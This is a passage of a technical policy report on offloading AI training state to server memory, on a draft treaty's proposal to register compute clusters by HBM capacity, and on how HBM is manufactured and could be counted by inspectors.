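With 4,096 tokens, the H200 would compute for 10 of every 38 milliseconds and wait for the rest, while the GH200 would not wait at all. But the 15,200 tokens needed to keep the H200 busy are not many for a training batch, so even the ordinary link is fast enough if the accelerator has room for the activations. Activations take up most of the HBM. In Yuan's tests with long and short texts on a GH200, training used 62 to 88 GB of its 96 GB, although the weights needed only a few GB.

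Mixture-of-experts models are harder to offload. The server has to copy all of a layer's experts but computes with only a few of them for each token, so the batch has to grow by roughly the ratio of total to active parameters. The 120-billion-parameter model in Yuan's tests is a mixture-of-experts model with 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). By the same calculation, hiding the copying would take about 350,000 tokens per batch on the ordinary link and about 20,000 on a GH200.

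Links also deliver their full speed only under good conditions. Afroz, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *10CACHE*, measured about 10 GB/s from normal server memory and 25 GB/s from pinned memory, which the operating system promises not to move, so that the accelerator can read it directly. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), on reinforcement learning with a full model on one server, reports that better use of pinned memory cut the optimizer's step from over a minute to 12.4 seconds. Pinning can waste memory, though. The standard software rounded each block up to a power of two, and the run crashed at 1,887 GiB, when unpinned memory had needed only 1,555. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

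Accelerators in the same server also compete for access to its memory. In the 16-chip servers that Rajbhandari's team used, each chip could read at 12 GB/s alone but only 3 GB/s when all 16 read at once. To get around this, the team had each chip fetch a different sixteenth of the weights, and the chips then exchanged the pieces over the much faster links between them.

### From ZeRO-Infinity to MegaTrain

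That solution was part of ZeRO-Infinity, which Rajbhandari's team published in 2021. An earlier system, ZeRO-Offload, moved the gradients and optimizer state to server memory but kept a full copy of the weights on every accelerator, so the model had to fit in one chip's memory. ZeRO-Infinity also moved the weights off the accelerators, and could store all three on solid-state disks when server memory ran out.

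On 512 V100s, ZeRO-Infinity could fit a model with 32 trillion parameters, about 50 times the previous limit. A single server with 16 V100s could hold a trillion parameters. ZeRO-Infinity's top speed was 49 trillion FLOP per second per chip, about 40% of the V100's rating. At 20 trillion parameters, this fell to 34 trillion FLOP per second, not because of the disks but because server memory had too little room for activations, which forced the team to use very small batches.

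These were tests of model size and speed, and the team did not train such a model to completion. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would have taken the 512 V100s about 150 years at their best speed. Rajbhandari's team concluded that memory no longer limited the size of a model, but that training one with tens of trillions of parameters in a reasonable time still required "massive leaps in compute".

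Later researchers mostly tried to keep the accelerator busy. Lian's team found that ZeRO-Offload left the GH200's accelerator idle for 40% to 50% of each update, partly because the CPU waited for every gradient before it changed any weights. In SuperOffload, their system, the CPU starts updating early and undoes the change if a later check finds a problem. In a long test, it undid 93 of the 79,000 updates that followed the first 1,000. For models small enough to train on one chip without offloading, up to about 3.5 billion parameters, SuperOffload was up to 67% faster than training entirely in HBM, because the CPU took over the optimizer's work and the freed HBM removed the need for recomputation.

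*Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, February 2026) presented a system that keeps the model in server memory and uses HBM as temporary working space. The same group published *MegaTrain*, which has nearly the same design, in April. Many of the measurements in the two papers are identical, so they amount to one body of evidence, though *MegaTrain* adds tests on cheaper chips.

The main results, in trillions of FLOP per second, compare MegaTrain with ZeRO-3 Offload, the older method:

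| Chip and server memory | Model size | MegaTrain | ZeRO-3 Offload |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200, 480 GB | 14 billion | 264 | about 143 |
| GH200, 480 GB | 32 billion | over 250 | ran out of memory |
| A100, 600 GB | 7 billion | 128 | 36 |
| A100, 600 GB | 14 billion | 122 | 10 |
| A100, 600 GB | 32 billion | 114 | ran out of memory |

The often-quoted speedup of 1.84 times comes from the first row. The H200 tests, with 1.5 TB of server memory and an ordinary link, covered models of 72 and 120 billion parameters. On the A100, MegaTrain reached 37% to 41% of the chip's rated speed, about as much as a well-run cluster achieves with everything in HBM. On the GH200 it reached 25% to 29%, because faster logic is harder to keep supplied with data. On a small four-layer model, the older methods were 12% to 23% faster than MegaTrain.

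The 120-billion-parameter result also depends on storing weights and gradients in 16 bits. The system keeps only Adam's averages in 32 bits, although *MegaTrain* advertises "full precision". This takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 TB for this model, which just fits. Adding the usual 32-bit master copy of the weights would bring the total to almost 1.9 TB, too much to fit.

In November, Yang, Lin and colleagues (*OOM*, 2026) tested MegaTrain against their own system, OOM, with 32-bit master copies throughout. On a server with four H100s and about 2 TB of memory, MegaTrain ran out of memory on a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. OOM, which is designed for such models, trained it at 10,900 tokens per second and used 1,612 GiB of memory. On a 35-billion-parameter model that both could train, OOM was 2.5 to 6.6 times as fast. The gap is consistent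 with the extra copying that experts require, though authors usually tune their own system better than a rival's.

### Fitting a model and finishing it

The longest runs in these papers are far shorter than the training of a leading model.

| System | Largest model shown to fit | Longest training reported |
|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Infinity | 32 trillion parameters on 512 V100s | speed tests |
| SuperOffload | 200 billion on 16 GH200s | 80,000 updates of a 175-billion-parameter model |
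| Horizon-LM and MegaTrain | 120 billion on one H200 | fine-tuning of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters |
| OOM | 122 billion on four H100s | 500 updates, or about 16 million tokens |

The fine-tuning runs trained existing models on about 276,500 maths problems. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 38% to 92.5% correct, within a fraction of a point of the result with older methods. OOM's error also stayed within 0.11% of standard software's. So offloading does not seem to harm training, as expected, since it changes where numbers are stored and leaves the arithmetic nearly the same. None of these papers reports pretraining a large model to a competitive standard. SuperOffload's run came closest, but even at the 55% utilization that Lian's team reached with a 13-billion-parameter model, 16 GH200s would need more than three and a half years to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

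Training on a single chip would take much longer. A dense model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs 2.4 trillion tokens and about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H200 at 30% utilization would take about 180 years to train it.

The model that Yuan's team actually loaded needs far less arithmetic because so few of its parameters are active. Training it on the same 2.4 trillion tokens would take 7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 8 years on one chip at 30% utilization, which would be hard to reach with such a sparse model on an ordinary link. OpenAI's own training run was much bigger. It reports using 2.1 million H100-hours, or 240 years on one chip.

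Yang's four H100s are a more practical example. At 10,900 tokens per second, they would take 7 years to train on 2.4 trillion tokens. Training the same model entirely in HBM requires at least 35 H100s if 30% of memory is set aside. At 40% utilization, those would finish in about four months. Offloading therefore cuts the number of chips by a factor of nine and makes the run about 21 times as long. Most of the delay comes from having fewer chips. The rest comes from lower efficiency, since the four chips run at only about 17% utilization and so use 2.4 times as many chip-hours.

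### Capacity as a barrier

Offloading removes the memory minimum as a hard limit. One accelerator can in principle train any model whose state fits in server memory, as long as each layer and its activations fit in HBM. Yuan's team puts server memory at $5 to $12 per gigabyte, so 1.5 TB would cost $7,500 to $18,000, less than one H100, although the 2026 shortage may have pushed prices above that range.

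Offloading does not reduce the minimum number of chips needed for compute, and raises it if utilization falls. At 30% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit, needs 54 H200s to finish in two years or about 285 to finish in four and a half months, however much memory the servers have. Most runs above that limit already needed more chips for speed than for memory, so offloading does little to help a cheat.

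Offloading is much more useful to someone modifying a large existing model. For the further training of Kimi K2 on 52 billion tokens, two B200s could do the arithmetic in 100 days, but holding the training state in HBM would take 84. If offloading worked as well as in Yang's test, four B200s would be enough, in servers with a total of 16 TB of memory. This estimate is optimistic because Kimi K2 is sparser than Yang's model, the servers would have to exchange data over a network, and none of these teams has tried a mixture-of-experts model of that size. Still, the real number is probably much closer to four than to 84.

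Disks in a single server could hold the 16 TB, but they are slow to read and write. Each update would read and rewrite 12 TB of master weights and averages, which takes about 16 minutes at the 25 GB/s that Rajbhandari's team gives for the disks in one of its servers. With 4 million tokens per update, reading and writing the disks would alone take nearly five months over the training run. When Yuan's team ran Ratel, an existing disk-based system, on a GH200, it reached only 2 to 11 trillion FLOP per second, apparently because of the disks.

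Some accelerators can train this way without HBM. Gaming cards use GDDR, a cheaper kind of fast memory that sits on the circuit board. Under MegaTrain, an RTX 3090 with 24 GB of GDDR trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 30 trillion FLOP per second. With OOM, four RTX 4090s processed up to 11,600 tokens per second on the 35-billion-parameter model, about a quarter of what four H100s achieved, though on shorter texts.

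HBM still makes offloaded training faster. Yang's team cut the time per update from 8.5 to 5.0 seconds by keeping some experts' training state in HBM instead of copying it each time. Large developers can also offload only part of the training state. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that moving the master weights and Adam's averages out of HBM between updates frees 15 to 20 GB per chip for DeepSeek-V3 and adds only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each update.

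A verifier therefore cannot treat a small cluster's limited HBM as proof that the cluster is harmless. Too little HBM slows a run, by a factor of about two in Yang's example and by very little for a dense model with large batches. A rule against pretraining can instead rely on the minimum number of chips needed for the computation, but a rule against modifying large models cannot, because that computation takes only a handful of chips.

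## Registering computer clusters by how much memory they hold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, which it calls post-training. Inspectors can enforce these limits only at sites they know about, so the treaty also requires states to register every cluster of chips above a certain size. The first version, from November 2025, set that size at the computing speed of 16 H100s. A later version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

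### Why the rules counted speed

A cluster's speed determines how long it takes to reach a limit on total FLOP. Scher's team calculates that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would need about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years. A single unregistered cluster is therefore poorly suited to training a banned new model, but it is fast enough for banned post-training, since 10²³ FLOP would take between ten weeks and six months.

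Computing speed is also easy to define. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer triggers based on FLOP because they are objective and some laws already use them. They would use measures of memory traffic and of the links between chips only for secondary checks, because these are too complex and variable to trigger a pause. That objection concerns memory speed and applies much less to capacity, which is a single number on a specification sheet.

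The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. This is a good reason to limit total FLOP, but it doesn't explain how to identify a cluster that might exceed the limit.

The best-known earlier rule for clusters also used speed. A 2023 US executive order, in effect until January 2025, required reports on data centers capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, with networking of 100 gigabits per second, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. That speed is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, or 6,300 times the treaty's threshold of 16. Scher's team set the threshold this low partly to make the training limits hard to evade. Part of their reason for not setting it lower is that few individuals own 16 H100s, and that they expect clusters of fewer than 100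 chips to be quite difficult to find. They still think the threshold might have to fall to eight H100s.

### The 1,280 GB test

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that registering clusters by speed alone leaves a gap, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman's simulations, which extrapolate well beyond published experiments, suggest that many small clusters, each below the registration threshold, could together train models that the treaty forbids. Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of HBM, however slow it is. At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds the training state of at most 80 billion parameters, not counting the memory needed for activations.

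Rahman's May 2026 paper presents this as a recommendation to Scher's team, but the change was already public. Rahman and Scher's team both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the new definition on April 9. The old definition, based on speed alone, still appears in *Article II*, a copy of the treaty on the book website If Anyone Builds It.

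The table shows how many chips of each type it takes to exceed each threshold. The counts are calculations from rated speeds and capacities.

| Chip | HBM per chip (GB) | Chips to exceed the speed of 16 H100s | Chips to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, larger version | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| H100 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 | 24 | 9 |
| B200 | 192 | 8 | 7 |
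| B300 | 288 | 7 or 8 | 5 |
| Rubin | 288 | 4 | 5 |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 | 18 | 41 |

The B200 row uses Rahman's figures, and other versions of the chip can change one of the two counts by one. Nvidia's rack version is rated slightly faster, so seven are enough to exceed the speed threshold. The version for ordinary servers has 180 GB of memory, so it takes eight to exceed the memory threshold.

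The memory test makes the most difference for two slow chips, the older A100 and the newer Trainium3. It adds nothing for H100s, because they define both thresholds, for Google's TPU v6e, which has very little memory, or for Rubin. Four Rubins do about 16 PFLOP/s, just over the speed threshold of 15.8, but they have only 1,152 GB of memory, which is below the memory threshold. If speed keeps growing faster than memory capacity, clusters of new chips will usually reach the speed threshold first, and the memory test will mainly cover older chips.

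The treaty's definition of speed also allows a count that multiplies speed by the number of bits in each value, but it doesn't specify which number format to use. The choice hardly matters for an H100, because halving the bits doubles the speed. But Rubin is more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the result more than doubles, and two Rubins counted in 8-bit would exceed the threshold.

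### How heavy the burden is

As chips gain memory, a threshold fixed in gigabytes covers clusters with fewer chips. In 2020, it took 33 of the original A100s to exceed 1,280 GB, and in 2025 it took five B300s. Two Rubin Ultra packages would have been enough in the version Nvidia first announced, but it would take six or seven of the smaller versions reportedly being tested.

Rahman rates the burden of the memory test as low, arguing that research workstations, rendering farms and "DGX-class servers (640 GB)" all fall well below its threshold. But 640 GB is the figure for a server with eight H100s. With eight H200s it is 1,128 GB, with B200s 1,440 GB and with Rubins about 2,000 GB. Anyone who buys even one current eight-chip Nvidia server therefore has to register it.

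The memory test isn't really the cause of this, because the number of chips needed to reach the speed threshold has fallen even faster. Parshall counts one eight-chip B200 server as about 18 H100-equivalents, so its owner would have to register it under the speed test alone. The memory test adds a burden only for clusters that exceed the memory threshold but not the speed threshold, such as those with 10 to 16 H200s or 17 to 50 of the larger A100s.

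*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of about this size. Austrian humanities researchers use it for work such as reading handwritten texts. The main site, in Graz, has 12 H200s with 1,692 GB of HBM. These are at most as fast as 12 H100s, so the speed test would cover the site only if its eight smaller cards made up the difference. Once registered, the site would have to accept continuous monitoring of its chip use, update its entry every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The whole project has the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff, so the burden would not be low. Rahman does not estimate how many such sites there are.

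Rahman also describes the rule as covering only clusters with "4,000 GB of HBM or more", usually 17 or more chips. This contradicts the proposed threshold of 1,280 GB, and 17 H100s have only 1,360 GB. The larger number may come from an example elsewhere in the paper, a set of 50 A100s with 4,000 GB. A 4,000 GB threshold would be nearly useless, because it takes 29 H200s or 21 B200s to reach it, and the speed test covers much smaller clusters of either chip. Rahman presumably meant 1,280 GB, so the rule covers much smaller clusters than this description suggests.

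The wording also matters for rendering farms. Rahman and MIRI's announcement refer to HBM, but the treaty refers to "accelerator memory", which seems to include the GDDR on gaming and workstation cards. Fourteen workstation cards with 96 GB each would exceed the treaty's threshold, but would not count under a rule that covered only HBM.

### Changing the threshold over time

A threshold meant to limit model size should stay fixed in gigabytes, even though more owners will have to register as chips gain memory, because new chips don't change how much memory a model needs. If the threshold were always the memory of 16 current chips, it would now be 4,608 GB, and an unregistered cluster could hold the training state of a model with 288 billion parameters instead of 80 billion.

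There is even a case for lowering the 1,280 GB threshold. A developer who stores the optimizer's state in smaller formats needs only 9 or 10 bytes per parameter, so a cluster with that much memory could hold up to about 140 billion parameters. Training methods also improve, and Scher's team cites an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The team infers that the size of cluster worth monitoring would have to fall just as fast. The treaty restricts research into better training methods and the design of faster chips, which should slow the shift toward smaller clusters once it is in force.

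The treaty leaves changes to the threshold to its technical body. Al Ramiah's team suggests an expert panel that meets regularly and has the power to act quickly. The EU's AI Act sets a precedent by allowing the European Commission to update FLOP thresholds without full parliamentary approval. The panel could test new models on a broad set of tasks and lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier results with less computing. These proposals are about FLOP, but a panel could use the same tests to see whether smaller models were catching up with larger ones, and adjust the memory threshold accordingly.

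Reducing the duties of small owners seems a better way to ease the burden than raising the threshold. The treaty already allows different verification methods for different clusters, depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are. A university with one server could report its serial numbers and accept an occasional visit, while a large data center would have inspectors on site.

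### Confirming how much memory is installed

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. An inspector who knows the type of each chip can then calculate the total memory by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the memory each one holds. The treaty requires the register to list the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, but does not require it to list their memory. The register should include memory too, because chips sold under one name can hold different amounts, as the rack and server versions of Rubin do.

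An inspector could compare serial numbers with the maker's records, or run a program that fills the memory and times how fast the chip reads it back. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's GB200, which joins B200-type accelerators to a CPU, reading speed stayed at about 4,700 GB/s until the data filled 90% of the accelerator's memory. It dropped sharply once the data no longer fit, which would show the inspector how much HBM the accelerator has.

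Such a test proves only that a chip has at least a certain amount of memory, but someone cheating would want to understate the amount. Altered software might hide part of the HBM from the test. Parshall also considers a state that refits chips with more memory than their makers installed. Physical checks on a random sample would be harder to evade. An X-ray could presumably show how many stacks are in a package, though counting the layers in each stack would be harder.

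### Whether server memory should count

The treaty puts no limit on the ordinary memory in a server. This weakens the memory test where it would be most useful, in preventing illegal post-training of large models. A trillion-parameter model's training state is far too large for an unregistered cluster's HBM, but offloading the state to server memory removes much of that barrier.

Counting server memory would close the gap but cover far too many systems, because even a server with a few small accelerators could exceed 1,280 GB. Owners can also add or remove memory modules in minutes, which they cannot do with HBM.

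The GB200's sharp drop in speed occurred in a test that let the system move data automatically as it ran out of room. Training software that plans its transfers in advance loses much less speed, so the test doesn't justify ignoring server memory. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the threshold to HBM alone but also have owners of registered clusters declare their server memory. Inspectors would then know which of those clusters could hold a very large model.

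### Limits on the links between chips

Other proposals restrict how fast chips can exchange data. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have more than 25 gigabits per second of connections between servers. MIRI explains that this threshold is slower than the links used for AI training but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centers. The Austrian project has six more H200s at a second site in Krems. If the connection to Graz is faster than 25 gigabits per second, the two sites form a single cluster with 18 H200s.

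Parshall thinks this limit does little to constrain cheaters, and notes that nobody can enforce it when the chips are sold. An owner can change a cable or a network setting after an inspector has left, whereas HBM is fixed in the chip package at the factory. Memory is therefore the better basis for deciding who must register. Rahman also considers capping the speed of internet connections, but rejects the idea because it would burden the public enormously and do little to stop a state.

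Limits on link speed are more promising inside data centers that inspectors already monitor. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text a model in use reads and writes, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not to the owner's code.

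Any limit on the size of such a group has to include memory. A group of 128 H100s has enough HBM to hold the training state of a model with 640 billion parameters, and a group of 128 Rubins has enough for 2.3 trillion. At 40% utilization, those Rubins could also perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight weeks without exchanging any data with other groups. A rule that fixes only the number of chips in a group would become weaker with each chip generation, so it should also cap the group's total memory and computing speed.

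## How HBM is made and who can make it

A limit on memory is easier to enforce if inspectors know how much HBM exists, and they have to start counting at the factories. Making HBM takes more than 700 steps, all but about 20 of which are the same as for the DRAM in a laptop, so an ordinary DRAM plant can already perform most of them.

### From silicon to DRAM dies

Production starts with wafers, polished discs of silicon 300 mm across. Japanese companies, chiefly Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply as much as 70% of them, according to a report cited by TrendForce (2025). A chip plant builds hundreds of copies of a circuit on each wafer and later cuts the wafer into dies.

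Micron uses three kinds of wafer for HBM. The first carries the DRAM dies for the body of the stack, which have vertical connections through them. The second carries thicker DRAM dies for the top, which need no such connections because nothing sits above them. The third carries base dies. A 12-layer stack takes eleven dies from the first kind of wafer and one from each of the others. An inspector who counted only DRAM wafers with vertical connections would miss a twelfth of the stack's memory.

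The vertical connections take up space, so an HBM die is larger than an ordinary memory die of the same capacity. Patel and colleagues give a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's HBM3 and 0.296 for its older DDR4, an ordinary server memory. At the HBM3 density, a 2 GB die covers 100 square millimetres and about 640 fit on a wafer. An H100 contains 40 such dies, so one wafer could supply at most 16 H100s, even if every die worked.

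HBM now needs more than three times as much wafer area per bit as conventional DRAM, according to S&P Global (2026), and the ratio rises with each generation. The density difference between SK Hynix's two products accounts for a factor of about 1.85. Much of the rest probably comes from lost dies and stacks.

### Vertical connections and thinning

Applied Materials' *HBM*, an equipment maker's account, counts about 700 steps for conventional DRAM and about 19 more for HBM. Ten of the extra steps are on the front of the wafer and nine on the back. In outline:

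1. After building the transistors, the plant etches holes about 5 micrometres wide into the silicon.
2. It lines each hole with an insulator, adds a thin metal coating and fills the hole with copper by electroplating. An empty pocket in the copper makes a bad connection.
3. It adds the remaining wiring and forms tiny metal bumps on the front of the wafer.
4. It attaches the wafer face down to a temporary carrier, grinds away the back, and etches it until the copper shows.
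5. It forms bumps on the back as well and removes the carrier.

After grinding, today's HBM dies are roughly 1/25 of the thickness of conventional DRAM, according to An and Zhao (2026) in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*. Dies this thin bend easily, so plants add a film to the back to counteract the bending. In a 16-layer HBM4 stack, each die below the top one would be only 20 to 25 micrometres thick, with gaps of about 5 micrometres between dies.

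The tools for these steps come from a small group of suppliers. Applied Materials says it receives over 50% of spending on HBM packaging equipment. Its American rival Lam Research sells machines that etch, line and fill the holes, and according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up*, all major memory makers use them. Both accounts are promotional, but they are compatible because a plant can buy different tools from each company. Two smaller companies, Camtek and Onto, make optical systems that check the bumps.

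Patel and colleagues note that the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers a plant can put through the steps that form the vertical connections. An inspector could use the same measure, because a plant that makes only ordinary memory has little use for the machines that perform these steps.

### Testing and stacking

Producers stack only dies that pass a test. If 90% of dies worked and a producer stacked them untested, 28% of 12-layer stacks would contain twelve working dies.

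The producers use two main methods to join the layers. Samsung and Micron place a film between each pair of dies, then press and heat every layer in turn. SK Hynix melts all the joints of a stack at once and fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens. Hsu's *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (2025) explains that pressing each layer at over 300°C takes longer and puts the dies under more stress than SK Hynix's method. For its 12-layer stacks, SK Hynix also presses each layer lightly, at a lower temperature, before melting all the joints at once.

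All three therefore need thermocompression bonders, machines that pick up a die, align it to within a few micrometres or less, and press it into place. Hanmi, a South Korean company, had a near monopoly on bonders for HBM in 2025. It supplied all of SK Hynix's until late 2024, when SK Hynix placed a large order with a rival, Hanwha. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's plants. Patel and colleagues estimate that without them, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. Hanwha's machines had not arrived, and bonders from a third supplier, ASMPT, did not work for SK Hynix's 12-layer HBM3E. SK Hynix then placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

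So a producer depends on its bonder supplier long after buying the machines. TrendForce's report also names a Japanese company, NAMICS, as almost the only supplier of the material that fills the gaps.

Bonders can also be counted. A month's shipments of Vera Rubin racks contain 576,000 HBM stacks of 12 layers each, so bonders have to place about 6.9 million DRAM dies to make them.

### How much is lost

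If every joint has the same chance of succeeding, and one failure ruins the stack, then:

stack yield = (success rate per joint)^(number of joints)

A stack has one joint for each DRAM layer, since the lowest layer sits on the base die.

| Success per joint | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
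| 80% | 17% | 7% | 3% |

Patel and colleagues publish the same calculation for a 99% yield per joint. Their figure of 92% for 8 layers is right, but their 87% for 12 layers is slightly too low and is actually the result for 14 joints. They also warn that the formula is too optimistic for tall stacks because small flaws add up. For example, a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer can spoil the alignment several layers higher.

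At a 99% yield per layer, a producer has to start about 1,130 12-layer stacks to finish 1,000, and throws away about 1,500 DRAM dies that had passed their tests. The shorter stacks that Nvidia is reportedly considering for Rubin Ultra would waste fewer dies. The same supply of good dies would make 56% more 8-layer stacks than 12-layer ones, of which 50 percentage points come from the lower layer count and the rest from the higher stack yield.

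Patel thinks more loss occurs on the wafers, before stacking, than in stacking itself, largely because the vertical connections must carry enough power to the top of the stack. SK Hynix increased the number of power connections almost sixfold in HBM3E, which cut one voltage drop by up to 75%. TrendForce likewise describes the yield of the vertical connections as a critical bottleneck at 12 or 16 layers.

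All three companies have lower yields for HBM than for conventional memory, and in August 2025 Patel's team judged Samsung's HBM yields to be the worst of the three. Exact figures are scarce. If 70% of the 640 dies on an HBM3 wafer passed their tests and 92% of the resulting 8-layer stacks worked, the wafer would supply enough memory for about ten H100s, compared with 16 if there were no losses. An inspector who knows only how many wafers a plant has started can therefore calculate its maximum output, but needs its test records to estimate its actual output more closely.

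Poor yields would be ruinous for a company but perhaps not for a government that wants a few thousand stacks. If each joint had only an 80% chance of working, one in six 8-layer stacks would still work. A government could also make 4-layer stacks, and 41% of those would work.

### Base dies and what HBM4 changed

HBM4 doubles the number of data pins, so it has 32 separately accessible channels instead of 16 and needs more vertical connections in every DRAM die. JEDEC also raised the permitted height of a stack from 720 to 775 micrometres, the normal thickness of a wafer, which makes 16 layers possible with bumps. Without that change, producers would have had more reason to adopt hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper and leaves no gap between dies. Patel and colleagues describe hybrid bonding as extremely difficult even for two layers. An and Zhao, writing in August 2026, still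 treat its use in HBM as a future development, and Hsu's roadmap shows all three producers adopting it for HBM5 stacks of more than 20 layers.

HBM4 also changed who makes the base die. A base die that handles more data without overheating needs the kind of transistors found in processors. SK Hynix and Micron have no production of their own for FinFETs, the type with a raised fin that advanced logic has used for years, so they have to turn to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Hsu expected the following arrangements in August 2025:

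| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM generation for HBM4 | 1b | 1c | 1-beta |
| Standard HBM4 base die | TSMC, 12 nm | Samsung's own logic division, 4 nm | Micron's Hiroshima plant, older transistor type |
| Standard HBM4E base die | TSMC, 12 nm | Samsung's own logic division | TSMC, 4 nm |

Nanometre sizes name manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means a newer one. TSMC has also offered base dies on its 5 nm process. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* reports that they take up 39% of the area of the 12 nm version and use 35% of the power at the same speed.

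Every stack contains exactly one base die, so the number of base dies TSMC delivers to SK Hynix shows how many HBM4 stacks SK Hynix could have made, without relying on SK Hynix's own records. From HBM4E, the same would be true of Micron, but still not of Samsung.

Some customers will go further and have base dies designed for their own accelerators. This custom HBM moves circuits from the logic die to the base die and replaces the 2,000 or so standard data connections with fewer than 1,000. Data travels a shorter distance, about 2 mm instead of 6 mm by Hsu's figures, which saves power. Such a stack would probably be useless in any other accelerator.

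### From the finished stack to the accelerator

The producer runs a final test on the complete stack and ships it unpackaged, as what Micron calls a "known good stacked die". A packaging plant, most often TSMC's, then mounts it on the interposer beside the logic die and seals everything into one package.

Failures are most expensive during packaging, because the plant may lose a logic die and several good stacks along with the bad one. Packaging yields are mostly confidential, but if mounting each stack succeeded 99.5% of the time, all the stacks would work in 96% of eight-stack packages. Some stacks also fail in use. Patel and colleagues cite data from large cloud companies in which HBM is the leading cause of accelerator failures. The number of stacks shipped therefore exceeds the number working in data centers.

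Opening a package shows exactly what is inside. For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, TechInsights took apart a server and found the expected 12 DRAM dies on a base die in each Micron stack it examined. Opening a package destroys the accelerator, so inspectors could do this only to a small sample.

### Serial numbers inside the stack

An inspector would prefer to read a serial number from each stack, which JEDEC's original HBM standard, JESD235, makes possible in principle. It gives every stack a test port and an identification register with fields for the maker, the place, year and week of manufacture, and a serial number. Anyone relying on these fields would first need to confirm that HBM4 keeps them, particularly in custom base dies.

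Before packaging, the memory producer can read the register with its own test equipment, as can a packaging plant with the right tools. After packaging, the test port normally connects only to the logic die, so reading the register takes software that the accelerator's designer controls, such as Nvidia's firmware, unless the designer has also brought the stack's separate test pins to the outside of the package. A data center's owner usually sees a serial number for the accelerator or its circuit board, but not for each stack.

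The register is for testing and has no protection against forgery, so someone who controls the firmware could report a false number. A more reliable record would link the two kinds of serial number at the packaging plant, where workers last handle the stacks and the logic die separately.

### Producers, shares and plants

Estimates of the three HBM producers' market shares are rough. fsignal, an unsigned website, gives SK Hynix about 57%, Samsung about 22% and Micron about 21%, without a clear date. These figures probably describe late 2025, because Deep Research Global, an investor newsletter, has Micron rising from 9% in the last quarter of 2024 to 21% a year later.

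Shares have likely moved since then. In June 2026, *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported that Samsung might overtake SK Hynix because of its HBM4. Company accounts don't establish current shares either. Micron's *2025 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, includes HBM in a business unit that also sells several kinds of ordinary memory and had revenue of $13.5 billion. A verifier would need production records to work out each company's share.

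SK Hynix makes HBM at Icheon and Cheongju in South Korea, and Samsung at Pyeongtaek. Micron makes its HBM wafers in Hiroshima, Japan, and stacks the dies in Taichung, Taiwan. The wafers therefore cross a border before stacking, which should leave customs records. Micron is an American company, but it makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

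The list of sites will soon be longer. Most of the dates below come from Micron (2026), in a call with investors in June.

| Planned plant | Company | Purpose | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Micron | HBM packaging | first half of 2027 |
| Idaho, first plant | Micron | DRAM | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | memory, in an existing building | significant shipments in mid-2027 |
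| Hiroshima, new plant | Micron | HBM | shipments in 2028 |
| Yongin, South Korea | SK Hynix | memory | from 2028 |
| Idaho, second plant | Micron | DRAM | first wafers in late 2028 |
| New York | Micron | DRAM | under construction since January 2026 |

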